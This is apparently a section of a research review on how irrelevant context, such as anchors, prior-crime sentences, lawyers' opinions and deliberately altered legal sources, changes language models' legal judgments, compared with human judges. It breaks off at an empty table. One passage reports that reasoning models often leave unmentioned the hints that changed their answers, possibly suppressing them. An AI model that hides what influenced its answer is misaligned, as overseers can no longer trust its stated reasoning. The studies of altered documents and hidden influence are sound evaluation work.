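If anchoring always acted in the same few layers, researchers could look there for the effect of a named charge. Huang and colleagues looked for such layers in Llama-3.1-8B using activation patching, which involves copying selected activations from a run on an intact prompt into a run on a disrupted one and checking how much of the original answer returns. The activations for the anchor mattered only before the middle layers. They therefore call the effect "shallow" and suggest that it arises while the model is still combining closely related words.

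That conclusion is based on ten questions and one model. It also depends on looking at the anchor's own position in the text. Information from any word has to move to the end of the prompt to affect the answer, and once it has moved, restoring the activations at the word's original position should change the answer little. An early effect at that position might therefore be normal for any influential word.

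Owusu and colleagues studied both a model's components and the connections between them. They kept selected connections as they were in the control prompt, replaced everything else with activations from the anchored prompt, and measured how much of the original gap between the two answers returned. Connections restored the gap better than components did. For high anchors in the basic Qwen model, connections scored 0.965 out of 1 across circuits of different sizes, compared with 0.657 for components.

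The important connections were in the early layers of the Llama models but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. Within a model, about two-thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors. Further training changed which connections mattered. For low anchors, the top 5% from the basic Qwen model recovered 0.917 of the gap in that model, but the top 5% from its instruction-trained version recovered only 0.291 when the researchers used them in the basic model. So there is probably no single "anchoring layer" to inspect in every model, and there is no evidence yet of one for criminal charges.

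In *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), Valencia-Clavijo measures the influence of the anchor without looking inside the model. The prompt has four parts: the scene, a comparison, the question and the anchor. The model scores the possible answers for all 16 combinations of parts, and the anchor's contribution is the average change from adding it to each combination of the other three. If *W* is one of those eight combinations and *s*(*W*) is the log-probability of a given answer, then

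contribution of the anchor = (1/8) × Σ [*s*(*W* with anchor) − *s*(*W*)].

In six small, mostly old models, high anchors usually raised the estimates, but the anchor's measured contribution did not always change in the same direction. An anchor can evidently change an answer partly by combining with other parts of the prompt. The same method could measure the contributions of the facts, the options, the question and the lawyer's opinion in the legal prompt. It would show whether the opinion raises the likelihood of "fraud" just as much when the facts are missing, as it should if the model is simply copying the opinion.

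### An earlier crime and the wrong act

Naming does not fully explain the effect of prior-crime sentences. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, adding such a sentence reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy much less than rewording the question did. But it reduced LLaMA3's accuracy more than rewording the question reduced any model's. LLaMA3 may have confused the earlier crime with the present one.

A failure to keep acts separate also appears in an audit of legal models. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, examined which phrases in a case description contributed to a model's judgment. They hid different combinations of ten phrases and recorded how the score for the judgment changed. The score is the log-odds of the judgment, added up over the words or word pieces in it. For two phrases, the joint effect is

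joint effect = score with both − score with the first − score with the second + score with neither.

If the score is 5 with both phrases, 1 with only the first, 2 with only the second, and 0 with neither, the joint effect is 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2. The same calculation extends to larger groups of phrases. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers marked each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases were misleading, such as descriptions of another defendant's acts.

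In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM, a legal model, correctly gave "assault" as the judgment for Andy. The phrases "slightly injured" and "bit" raised its score by 0.47 and 0.33. But "with a shovel", which describes Bob's weapon, raised it by 0.93, and "death", which Bob caused, lowered it by 1.04. Only 41.5% of the total strength of the effects came from legally acceptable combinations of phrases. BAI-Law, a legal model trained on Chinese texts, also reached the right judgment, and its figure was 44.5%.

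Chen, Huang and colleagues tested 100 cases from each of five collections, including LEVEN and CAIL2018, and found that more than half of the effects were unreliable in this sense. Their four models, two of them general-purpose, were fairly small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the effects involved only a few phrases at a time, and many cancelled each other out, as the effects of the shovel and the death nearly did in Andy's case.

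The scoring is rather strict because it counts a joint effect as unreliable if it includes even one forbidden phrase. A model that combined "shovel" with "death" to work out that Bob was the killer would be marked down for sound reasoning. Hiding phrases can also produce strange descriptions that a model would rarely be given. The figures are therefore better evidence that irrelevant details affect the scores than of how much of the reasoning is wrong.

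The audit did not test prior crimes, but its findings make it more plausible that they affect a model's answer because the model responds to an offence somewhere in the text without properly connecting it to a person and a time. A model that lets Bob's shovel affect Andy's charge might also let Zhao's earlier fraud affect the charge for taking the bracelet.

A person's job title can change a model's answer even when that person gives no opinion on the charge. In another of the audit's examples, two men rob a victim at knifepoint, and the prompt gives the victim's occupation. SaulLM answered "robbery" when the victim was a judge, lawyer or police officer, but "not mentioned" when the victim was a volunteer or programmer. A judge's quoted opinion could therefore affect the answer partly because the prompt includes the word "judge".

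### Could the model have learned the link from judgments?

The training explanation is plausible for prior crimes, but the evidence for it is indirect. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of people on trial for fraud have committed fraud before, compared with 4% of those on trial for theft. An earlier fraud would then be five times as common among fraud defendants. If the facts alone made theft three times as likely as fraud, adding the record would make fraud the more likely charge, by five to three. If the facts made theft 19 times as likely, the answer would still be theft, by 19 to five.

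If this explanation is right, a record should change answers mainly in unclear cases, and its effect should differ between crimes. In China, an earlier theft can lower the threshold for a new one, so courts have a legal reason to mention earlier thefts in theft judgments. A model trained on complete judgments might therefore give more weight to an earlier theft than to an earlier fraud. But a model trained only on the facts sections in CAIL2018 would have seen few criminal records and should have learned a weaker link.

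Small changes to the sentence could separate this explanation from naming and from confusion about who did what:

- "Zhao had previously committed fraud."
- "The assistant had previously committed fraud."
- "Zhao had previously reported a fraud to the police."

If the model has learned a link between a defendant's record and the charge, it should favour "fraud" mainly after the first sentence. If all three sentences had the same effect, naming fraud would be enough to explain it. If the first two had a similar effect and the third did not, the model would probably be responding to the report of an offence without keeping track of who committed it. Hu and colleagues used only the first kind of sentence, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

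The evidence for possible causes is stronger for quoted opinions than for prior crimes. Mammen and colleagues' results support an effect of the speaker's status, and the slot-machine experiments show that naming an option can make a model favour it even when no opinion is given. The model's tendency to agree with stated views may add to both effects, but it is hard to isolate when the speaker is a third party. Naming a prior crime probably contributes to its effect, and the difference between LLaMA3 and GPT-3.5 suggests that some models are also influenced by another cause. It is not yet known whether that cause is a learned association, an assumption that the prior crime is relevant, or confusion between the two acts.

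### Does the written reasoning mention the influence?

A judge might hope that a reasoning model's explanation would mention the lawyer's opinion if it affected the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions about science and other academic subjects. The prompts contained six kinds of hint, and the one based on sycophancy is the closest to an opinion sentence. Young counted how often a model acknowledged a hint in its reasoning when that hint had changed its answer.

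When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across the models, the rate for sycophancy hints was 53.9%, so models failed to acknowledge nearly half of the changes those hints caused. Young also cites earlier tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

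A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it in what they present. A milder explanation is that final answers are short and leave out much of the working, including the hint. Either way, a judge who saw only the final answer could read an argument about whether the assistant gave up the bracelet and find no mention of the lawyer's opinion.

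These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work that Young describes, three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a model wrote "the lawyer says fraud, but I should check the facts" and then chose fraud after a weak check, readers could disagree about whether it had admitted or denied the lawyer's influence.

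When a model's explanation mentions a quoted opinion or earlier crime, that can still be a useful warning that it affected the answer. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor more often on questions where the anchor had affected its estimates. But if the explanation doesn't mention a sentence, that is weak evidence that the sentence had no effect, especially for prior crimes. A prior-crime sentence looks like an ordinary part of the case, unlike Young's hints, which pointed towards an answer. A model could describe Zhao as "a dishonest person who deceived the assistant" without mentioning the earlier fraud that led to the description. Asking the question again without the prior-crime sentence, several times if necessary, would be a better check than searching the explanation for a mention of the crime.

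## Do recent models still follow irrelevant context?

Strong models from 2025 could usually ignore irrelevant facts and opinions in a simple legal task, but the same material often made their answers to a complicated one worse. The clearest evidence comes from *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on American bankruptcy law. Newer models have overtaken these three, but all three are far stronger than the models in the original charge-prediction experiment by Hu, Liu and colleagues.

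### Bankruptcy problems with computed answers

People who file for bankruptcy can keep some property from their creditors by claiming exemptions, such as one for up to $4,450 in a motor vehicle. Each US state has its own exemptions, and where debtors lived in the 730 days before filing determines which ones they can use. Servantez and colleagues turned the problem into five tasks, each of which depends on the ones before it:

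- find which state or federal exemptions the debtor may use;
- match each item of property to the exemptions that could cover it;
- work out how much of the item's value each exemption protects;
- calculate the smallest total that must stay unprotected;
- write out a full list of claims that achieves that total.

Experts translated the statutes into machine-readable form, and a computer program searched for the best legally valid list of claims. The researchers left out exemptions with a vague test, such as whether an item is "reasonably necessary". The answers are therefore much more certain than the charge in a disputed theft or fraud case.

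The researchers then added irrelevant facts, opinions or both to the descriptions. In one case, Megha and Dalia Joshi own a Bluetooth speaker, a cat, a wall hanging and a pistol. One irrelevant fact concerns a savings account containing $8,150. The account is in the debtor's name, but the money was an irrevocable gift to the debtor's 14-year-old nephew, so it does not belong to the debtor. The opinions are subjective statements about the property or the exemptions and have no legal force. The paper gives no example, but "Dalia is sure that no exemption covers the pistol" could be one.

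The table shows scores on the last and hardest task. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing answers.

| Model | Nothing added | Irrelevant facts | Opinions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.844 | 0.529 | 0.742 | 0.450 |
| o3 | 0.876 | 0.148 | 0.765 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.870 | 0.639 | 0.758 | 0.701 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.817 | 0.507 | 0.742 | 0.291 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.601 | 0.462 | 0.246 | 0.165 |

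The drops in F1 are probably larger than they look. Every score in the table fits the formula 2*a*/(1 + *a*), where *a* is a whole percentage. F1 takes this form if each list of claims is marked right or wrong as a whole and a wrong list counts as a missing answer. If the lists were scored this way, *a* is the percentage of correct lists, and irrelevant facts cut it from 78% to 8% for o3 and from 73% to 36% for GPT-5. Opinions cut it to 62% for o3 and 59% for GPT-5. All 13 models did worse on this task when either kind of statement was added.

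The added statements were the same in every task, but they barely changed the scores of GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first three. No score fell by more than 0.045, and some rose. Servantez and colleagues suggest that extra material may prompt more careful analysis of simple problems. Chance is a simpler explanation for the small rises, since each test had only 100 cases and the paper does not establish that the tests used the same ones. On the fourth task, the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro again changed little, but o3's score fell from 0.868 to 0.727 with both kinds of statement.

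A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to reintroduce an irrelevant fact. The scoring may also explain part of the sharp fall on the last task, because a mistake about one item seems to make the whole list count as wrong. When irrelevant facts were added, GPT-5's score for the unprotected total hardly changed (0.862 to 0.850), but its score for the list fell sharply. If GPT-5 had counted the nephew's $8,150 as the debtor's, the total would often have been wrong too. It may have treated the account as irrelevant when calculating the total but still put it on the list.

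The account is also a harder test than a remark about the weather, because a reader needs to know some law to see why it doesn't matter. The same is true of a mention of a prior crime. It looks relevant to a court, and only the definition of the offence shows that it isn't.

Even correct conclusions did not always help. In a separate test with more property, GPT-5 scored 0.650 when calculating the unprotected total. Its score rose to 0.917 when the prompt specified which states' laws applied, but fell to 0.588 when the prompt listed the exemptions that could cover each item. That list also lowered the scores of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Servantez and colleagues suspect that training teaches these models to reason from start to finish, so a half-solved problem disrupts them. If so, a lower score after a lawyer's opinion is added to the prompt does not necessarily mean that the model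 adopted the opinion.

### False opinions and false laws

A model can check a lawyer's opinion about Zhao against Article 264 and the facts, but it can't do this if the legal source itself is corrupted. If the prompt contained a forged Article 264 under which theft requires breaking into a building, a model that then cleared Zhao of theft would have reasoned correctly from a false major premise.

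*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models with false legal sources. Its 1,127 multiple-choice questions are about pairs of European Union laws in which one affects the other, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Each model answered without the documents, with the correct documents, and with versions that another model had rewritten to lead readers towards a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt included a warning that details in the documents might be incomplete or misleading.

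One question is which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced the rules for saithe but left an older one in force for herring. The altered version adds "UNIFORM" to the title, inserts a clause applying the regulation to all fishing voyages, and moves the herring provisions elsewhere. These changes make the new regulation seem to cover both fish.

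The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with results from the MedQA medical questions for comparison. Random guessing would score about 25% on the EU questions.

| Model | EU law, no documents | EU law, correct documents | EU law, altered documents | Medicine, no documents | Medicine, altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 18.9 |
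| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 18.8 |

It is hard to blame the models for some of these failures. To reject the altered fishing regulation, a model would have to remember the original or notice an inconsistency, and most human lawyers would struggle to do either. Following a changed legal text can even be correct. *Cited but Not Consulted* counted it as a failure when a model's verdict stayed the same after such a change.

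Still, altered documents made many of the models' correct answers wrong. GPT-OSS 120B answered 62.6% of the EU questions correctly without documents and only 13.4% with altered ones, so at least 79% of its initially correct answers became wrong. Some of those must have been lucky guesses, but surely not most. Altering only a fifth of the text also lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score from 88.4% to 35.7%.

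#### Are larger models easier to mislead?

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are worse at resisting false sources. The accuracy figures only weakly support this. Qwen-3 8B was slightly more accurate than Qwen-3 4B when given altered documents, and the two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same although one is six times the size of the other. The clearest differences are between models from different companies, which differ in training as well as size.

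Their index of resistance also exaggerates the trend. If *g* is accuracy with the correct documents and *a* is accuracy with the altered ones, the index is

1 − (*g* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) = (1 − *g*)/(1 − *a*).

The index is the error rate with correct documents divided by the error rate with altered ones, so a model can raise its index by making more mistakes with the correct documents. Llama-3.1 8B gets 0.320/0.682 = 0.47 and GPT-OSS 120B gets 0.075/0.866 = 0.09, but most of this fivefold difference reflects Llama's higher error rate with correct documents rather than greater resistance to altered ones. If Llama had matched GPT-OSS 120B's error rate with correct documents and kept its own with altered ones, its index would have been 0.075/0.682 = 0.11.

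The researchers suggest that reasoning models are more likely to rationalise whatever text they receive. They ran the GPT-OSS models at the "low" reasoning setting and gave Gemini a similar limit, so their results don't show whether longer reasoning would help or hurt.

#### Is law a special case?

Molfetta and colleagues also argue that models are more fragile in law than in medicine, where knowledge is more stable. This clearly holds for the two GPT-OSS models, which kept more than half of their medical answers right. But four of the other five scored lower in medicine than in law when given false text.

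The medical results may be more worrying. Correct documents raised medical scores by at most 3 percentage points, so the models hardly needed them. But altered text lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 86.9% to 18.8%. The model gave wrong answers to questions it could usually answer correctly without help, which is closer to following a lawyer's mistaken opinion than to applying an unfamiliar regulation.

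### Personal and procedural details in Chinese cases

Many details in a case file neither identify a charge nor support a legal argument, but could still influence the sentence. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) changed such details one at a time in Chinese criminal judgments and compared the prison terms that 16 models proposed. The 65 details they varied include the defendant's ethnicity and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online.

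The attributes described in the main text do not include criminal record. A criminal record would fit poorly, because the researchers wanted legally irrelevant attributes and a record can lawfully lengthen a sentence. They also removed some cases where an attribute could be legally relevant, such as bribery cases when testing for bias about occupation.

Changing an attribute altered the proposed sentence in more than 15% of cases on average, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Some of these changes may be noise, but 14 of the 15 models tested this way also showed systematic bias, meaning certain attributes consistently raised or lowered sentences.

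Two of the most influential attributes were the level of the court and the compulsory measure, a pretrial restraint such as bail or arrest. Both resemble a quoted opinion more than the defendant's sex does, because a model can infer from them how seriously officials viewed the case. An arrest may also be a sign of a criminal record, since Chinese law requires the arrest of some suspects who have offended before.

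Neither newer models nor larger ones were less biased. More accurate models tended to be more biased, which makes sense if they had learned both the lawful and the unlawful patterns in real sentencing. But most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length. The sentences they predicted were also off by more than five years on average, so the findings are a poor guide to the best models of 2026.

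### When the model has to consider someone's view

In *DefGen-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight models drafted defence opinions using a collection of 1,782 Chinese criminal cases. Each prompt contained the indictment and the defendant's own position, which a defence lawyer should consider but not simply repeat. The drafts tended to mirror the defendant's position, even when the evidence made that a poor strategy.

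In one case, the indictment described a burglary that escalated into an attempted robbery. The defendant admitted the acts but insisted that the intent was only to steal. The reference defence, which legal experts had reviewed, largely accepted that the crime was attempted robbery and asked for leniency because the offence was incomplete and the defendant had confessed. The model argued that the crime was theft and did not address facts in the indictment that pointed to robbery.

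So the model adopted the charge favoured by an interested party. But arguing for a lighter charge is a normal part of defence work, and the draft was a mistake only if the facts left no reasonable case for theft. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the models mirrored defendants, so this one example cannot show how common the problem is.

They address this by drawing the model's attention to the legally important parts of the indictment. A program identifies the type of crime from keywords, retrieves the relevant statutes, and scores each part of the indictment by its similarity to them. It then reduces the weight of the less relevant words inside the model if the model is open, or places markers around the important phrases if it is closed. The program doesn't change the defendant's statement. In the robbery case, the model then accepted the attempted robbery and argued for leniency.

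The gains were mostly in smaller models. For Qwen3-14B, a score for word overlap with the reference defence rose to 32.6, against 25.3 for the best alternative method. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose only from 24.7 to 25.4. Legal experts who assessed 50 cases also preferred the drafts with highlighting. But a draft can resemble the reference for many reasons, and none of these results shows how often a model adopted the defendant's claim. The method would also be risky for choosing a charge impartially, because the indictment is the prosecutors' view of the case.

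### Padding in questions from people without lawyers

Legal test questions usually contain only details that a lawyer considered worth including. People who represent themselves, who take part in about three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts, must decide what to include without a lawyer. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that ordinary legal tests therefore overestimate how well models would serve these people.

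To imitate a rambling account, they added sentences about beautiful scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, the collection of law exams that Mammen and colleagues also used. In one version, they put 10 or 30 of these sentences before the question and the same number after it. In another, they put two between consecutive sentences of the question and between the answer options. In a separate test, they added typing errors.

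Accuracy generally fell in all three models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini), but unevenly. Their ranking by accuracy also changed, though this may be chance, because with only 100 questions each score has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.

A description of scenery contains no answer or opinion, so any real effect it has must come from distraction. Hu, Liu and colleagues found hardly any effect from one remark about a fine day. Lou and Shin's results may differ because they used more text, adding at least 20 sentences in the version where the scenery surrounded the question. All three models are also small and fairly old, so a stronger model might handle the extra text easily.

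Someone describing a real dispute is more likely to mention details that seem relevant, such as an old conviction or a cousin who studied law and calls it fraud, than a lake at sunset. Lou and Shin expect such details to do more harm, but they did not test them.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the original experiment, with its prior-crime and opinion sentences, on models from late 2026. Chen and colleagues included GPT-5.2 in their tests but asked for articles of law, not a charge. *Judge AI* (2026) varied how sympathetic a defendant appeared to GPT, which is a different kind of influence.

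The closest test of newer models is Wu's *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which had 20 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, play jurors in 500 invented American cases. Each simulated juror chose a verdict from a list of charges or "not guilty", with and without an emotional courtroom statement from the defendant.

The statement changed the severity of 14% to 32% of verdicts, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 became more lenient in 8.8% of cases and harsher in 9.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 became more lenient in 7.9% and harsher in 13.7%. Fifteen of the 20 models became harsher on average, so they did not simply take the speaker's side, as the models in Zhang and colleagues' study tended to do.

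These changes are not necessarily errors, because the statement could support a real defence, such as self-defence, and Wu chose cases in which the verdict was debatable. Some verdicts would probably have changed by chance. The results show that newer models react to what a defendant says, but they do not show whether the models would follow a lawyer's unsupported opinion.

The evidence about criminal records comes from forecasting tasks. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged which defendants were more likely to reoffend. In its short explanations, it gave priority to past arrests and convictions, although these did not predict reoffending in that trial. In *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), a model trained specifically on court records predicted events such as release without bail. Changing the number of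 earlier cases affected its predictions more than changing any other attribute, but the average change in probability was only 0.0032.

Using a criminal record is reasonable in both of these tasks, unlike in the bracelet case. The GPT-4o-mini result still suggests that a general language model can apply associations it has already learned about offenders to a new case, as the learned-link explanation of prior-crime sentences requires.

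### Difficulty, strength and the kind of context

The kind of statement matters in Servantez and colleagues' easier tasks. The table gives F1 scores for matching each item of property to the exemptions that could cover it.

| Model | Nothing added | Irrelevant facts | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.824 | 0.837 | 0.858 |
| o3 | 0.816 | 0.832 | 0.871 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.533 |
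| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.478 | 0.472 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.313 | 0.335 | 0.143 |

Irrelevant facts had little effect on any of these models' scores here. Opinions did not lower the scores of GPT-5 or o3, but they more than halved those of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1. On the hardest task, irrelevant facts lowered the scores of GPT-5 and o3 more than opinions did, while opinions still had the larger effect on GPT-4.1.

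A plausible explanation is that a model can ignore an opinion most easily when it can work out the answer with confidence. Owusu and Feldman's finding that confident models were less susceptible to anchors is consistent with this. But ability is not the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 started only slightly behind GPT-5 on the matching task and still lost more than a quarter of its score when opinions were added.

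More capable models may be no less vulnerable to a false law, because a model that reads a statute closely and applies it faithfully can be misled when the statute is false. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the best use of the correct EU documents but was also among the most misled by the altered ones.

Zhao's bracelet case involves one act, one defendant and a short legal test, so it resembles the matching task more than the full list of claims. The best recent models would probably handle a lawyer's mistaken opinion there much better than the models of 2023 and 2024 did. A file with five defendants, each with a different record, and several incidents would be closer to the hardest bankruptcy task, and o3's sharp drop in performance on that task suggests that success on the bracelet case would be weak evidence of success on such a file. Adding the same statement about a prior crime to both kinds of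 file would test this.

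## Are models swayed more or less than human judges and jurors?

Human judges also give weight to information they know they should ignore, and recent models are less swayed by some of it than judges are. But no one appears to have tested lawyers on the charge-prediction questions that mention prior crimes or quote opinions, so any comparison has to rely on related experiments, most of which concern prison terms, damages or verdicts rather than the choice of a charge.

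### Legal professionals and a pair of dice

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, gave junior lawyers a case about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Each participant rolled dice to set the prosecutor's demand, which was always three or nine months because the dice were loaded. Participants then said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and chose a sentence as if they were the judge. The average sentence was 5.28 months after a demand of three months and 7.81 months after a demand of nine. The difference of 2.53 months is 42% of the six-month gap between the demands.

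In *Blind or Biased?*, a review of this research, Englich (2006) reports that 79% of participants called the number irrelevant to their decision. The other 21% can't easily explain the whole effect. If they had all copied the dice exactly and everyone else had ignored the dice, the averages would have differed by only about 1.3 months.

In a similar experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience also gave longer sentences after the higher demand, even though the instructions explained that the demand was a random number. Across these studies, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers but felt more certain.

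Some of the group's other experiments come closer to an opinion sentence. In one, a courtroom spectator shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!", and the shout influenced the sentences legal experts gave. In another, a computer science student played the prosecutor. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that judges gave sentences almost eight months longer when the student demanded 34 months rather than 12. Like the pupil whose opinion misled all of Hu, Liu and colleagues' models, the student had no legal expertise.

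These experiments may overstate the effect in court. People who are asked whether a demand is too high will find it harder to ignore than a remark somewhere in a file. Englich also cites analyses of real court files in which sentences followed prosecutors' requests, but that pattern could arise without anchoring, because prosecutors and judges respond to the same facts.

Wider research supports the basic finding. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* quotes a meta-analysis that found a similar pattern in civil and criminal cases, though somewhat weaker in criminal ones. Two of the researchers behind the dice study had also reported that numbers can shift estimates even when they flash by too quickly for anyone to notice. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, records that Röseler and colleagues (2021) made two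 close, preregistered attempts to reproduce this and found no sign of it. This doesn't contradict the dice result, since everyone in that experiment saw the number, but it does make an independent repeat of the experiment more desirable.

### Judges who tried to disregard what they knew

Wrong opinions and irrelevant records resemble inadmissible evidence, which a judge may see but must not use. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, gave American judges invented cases with and without such information. The table compares judges who never saw the information with judges who saw it and ruled it inadmissible. In the two settlement cases, the judges did not have to rule on the settlement demand, but they read a reminder that the law excluded it as evidence.

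| Information | Decision | Judges who never saw it | Judges who had to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured man's settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Injured man's settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private admission to a lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Sexual history of an alleged rape victim | Convicted the defendant | 49.1% | 20.0% |
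| Plaintiff's old convictions for swindling | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |

The result in the last row is the closest match to a prior-crime sentence, and also the weakest. A faulty machine had injured a mechanic's arm, and the manufacturer wanted the judge to know that the mechanic had once swindled elderly people out of their savings. His most recent conviction was 14 years old. Judges who excluded the convictions awarded 12% less on average, but a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 13 experiments. The researchers could not tell whether the judges disbelieved his account of the pain or disliked him. He was also the person suing, so the judges were not deciding whether he had committed another crime.

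Judges who choose to exclude evidence may differ from judges in general, which could skew the other rows. Counting every judge who saw the evidence avoids this problem and gives similar results. Of all the judges who read about the sexual history, whether or not they excluded it, 17% convicted the defendant.

Wistrich and colleagues found that judges could disregard some information, such as a confession that the police had obtained in violation of the right to counsel. Knowing what a search had turned up also didn't affect judges' decisions about whether the police had had good enough grounds for it. The researchers still conclude that judges are generally unable to ignore relevant but inadmissible information.

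This finding is about "relevant" information, so it may not apply to Zhao's case. The plaintiff's admission to a lawyer was the best evidence in the dispute, and the law excludes it to protect private legal advice. A judge who secretly used it might reach a more accurate verdict. In Zhao's case, the earlier fraud is almost no evidence of whether the assistant gave up the bracelet, so a judge who struggled to disregard the admission might have no trouble ignoring the fraud.

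### Jurors and criminal records

Mock jurors also have trouble disregarding evidence when told to. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* combines 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably pushed verdicts in the direction it supported, and a judge's instruction to ignore it did not remove the effect. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible. When a judge allowed evidence over a lawyer's objection, the objection seems to have drawn attention to the evidence and increased its influence.

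Wistrich and colleagues cite experiments by Doob and Kirshenbaum, Greene and Dodge, and Hans and Doob in which people were more likely to find a defendant guilty if they knew of an earlier conviction. In Doob and Kirshenbaum's experiment, this happened even though a judge had told jurors to use the record only for a limited purpose. These results are about whether a defendant is found guilty, not which crime fits the facts. A juror who thinks "once a criminal, always a criminal" has a reason to convict Zhao of whatever the prosecutor has charged, but no reason to choose fraud over theft.

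A criminal record can also change how jurors reason without changing the outcome. *This Is Your Sword* describes a mock civil trial in which a plaintiff's prior convictions had no direct effect on the outcome. But only jurors who heard about the convictions treated the case as a contest of credibility, in which believing one side meant disbelieving the other. Verdicts alone would not have revealed this influence, just as accuracy scores do not reveal a shift in a model's probabilities that leaves its answer the same.

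### The same cases for judges and models

The strongest comparisons give a model the materials that judges have already read. In *Judge AI*, the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Across four versions of the appeal, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and precedent either supported or opposed the lower court's decision. Sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent closely, as law students had in the same experiment.

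Posner and Saran could not make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude wrote and they lightly edited, they describe asking the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it outright to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Asking for a prediction should have changed the task from applying the law to forecasting a court's decision, but GPT-4o apparently kept applying the law, which makes it a poor forecaster of these judges.

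A war crimes appeal is far from a judge's ordinary work, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) also repeats an experiment about a car accident. A woman is badly injured while a friend is driving, and her pain and other non-economic losses come to $750,000. Nebraska law would allow the full sum, but Kansas law, as the materials present it, caps it at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

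Klerman and Spamann varied three things in their experiment. The court was either in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened, or in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which they took to be the state where both people lived. The accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. Details such as a job as a paramedic or a drug dealer made one person more sympathetic than the other. These variations produced eight versions of the case. Each of 61 federal judges decided one version, and GPT-5 decided each version 25 times.

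GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges were not spread evenly over the versions, and their figure rises to about 61% if each version counts equally, as it did for GPT-5. Their results ranged from about 18% in one of the South Dakota versions to 100% in two of the Wyoming ones.

Posner and Saran report no significant effect of sympathy on either the judges or GPT-5, but the evidence of no effect is much stronger for GPT-5, whose answers never varied with sympathy. Their regression estimates that judges were 21 percentage points more likely to apply the cap when the driver was the sympathetic party. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points less likely to 52 points more likely, so sympathy may have influenced the judges a good deal.

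The results for other models show how much depends on which one a court uses.

| Decision-maker | Followed the law | Affected by rule or standard | Affected by accident location |
|---|---|---|---|
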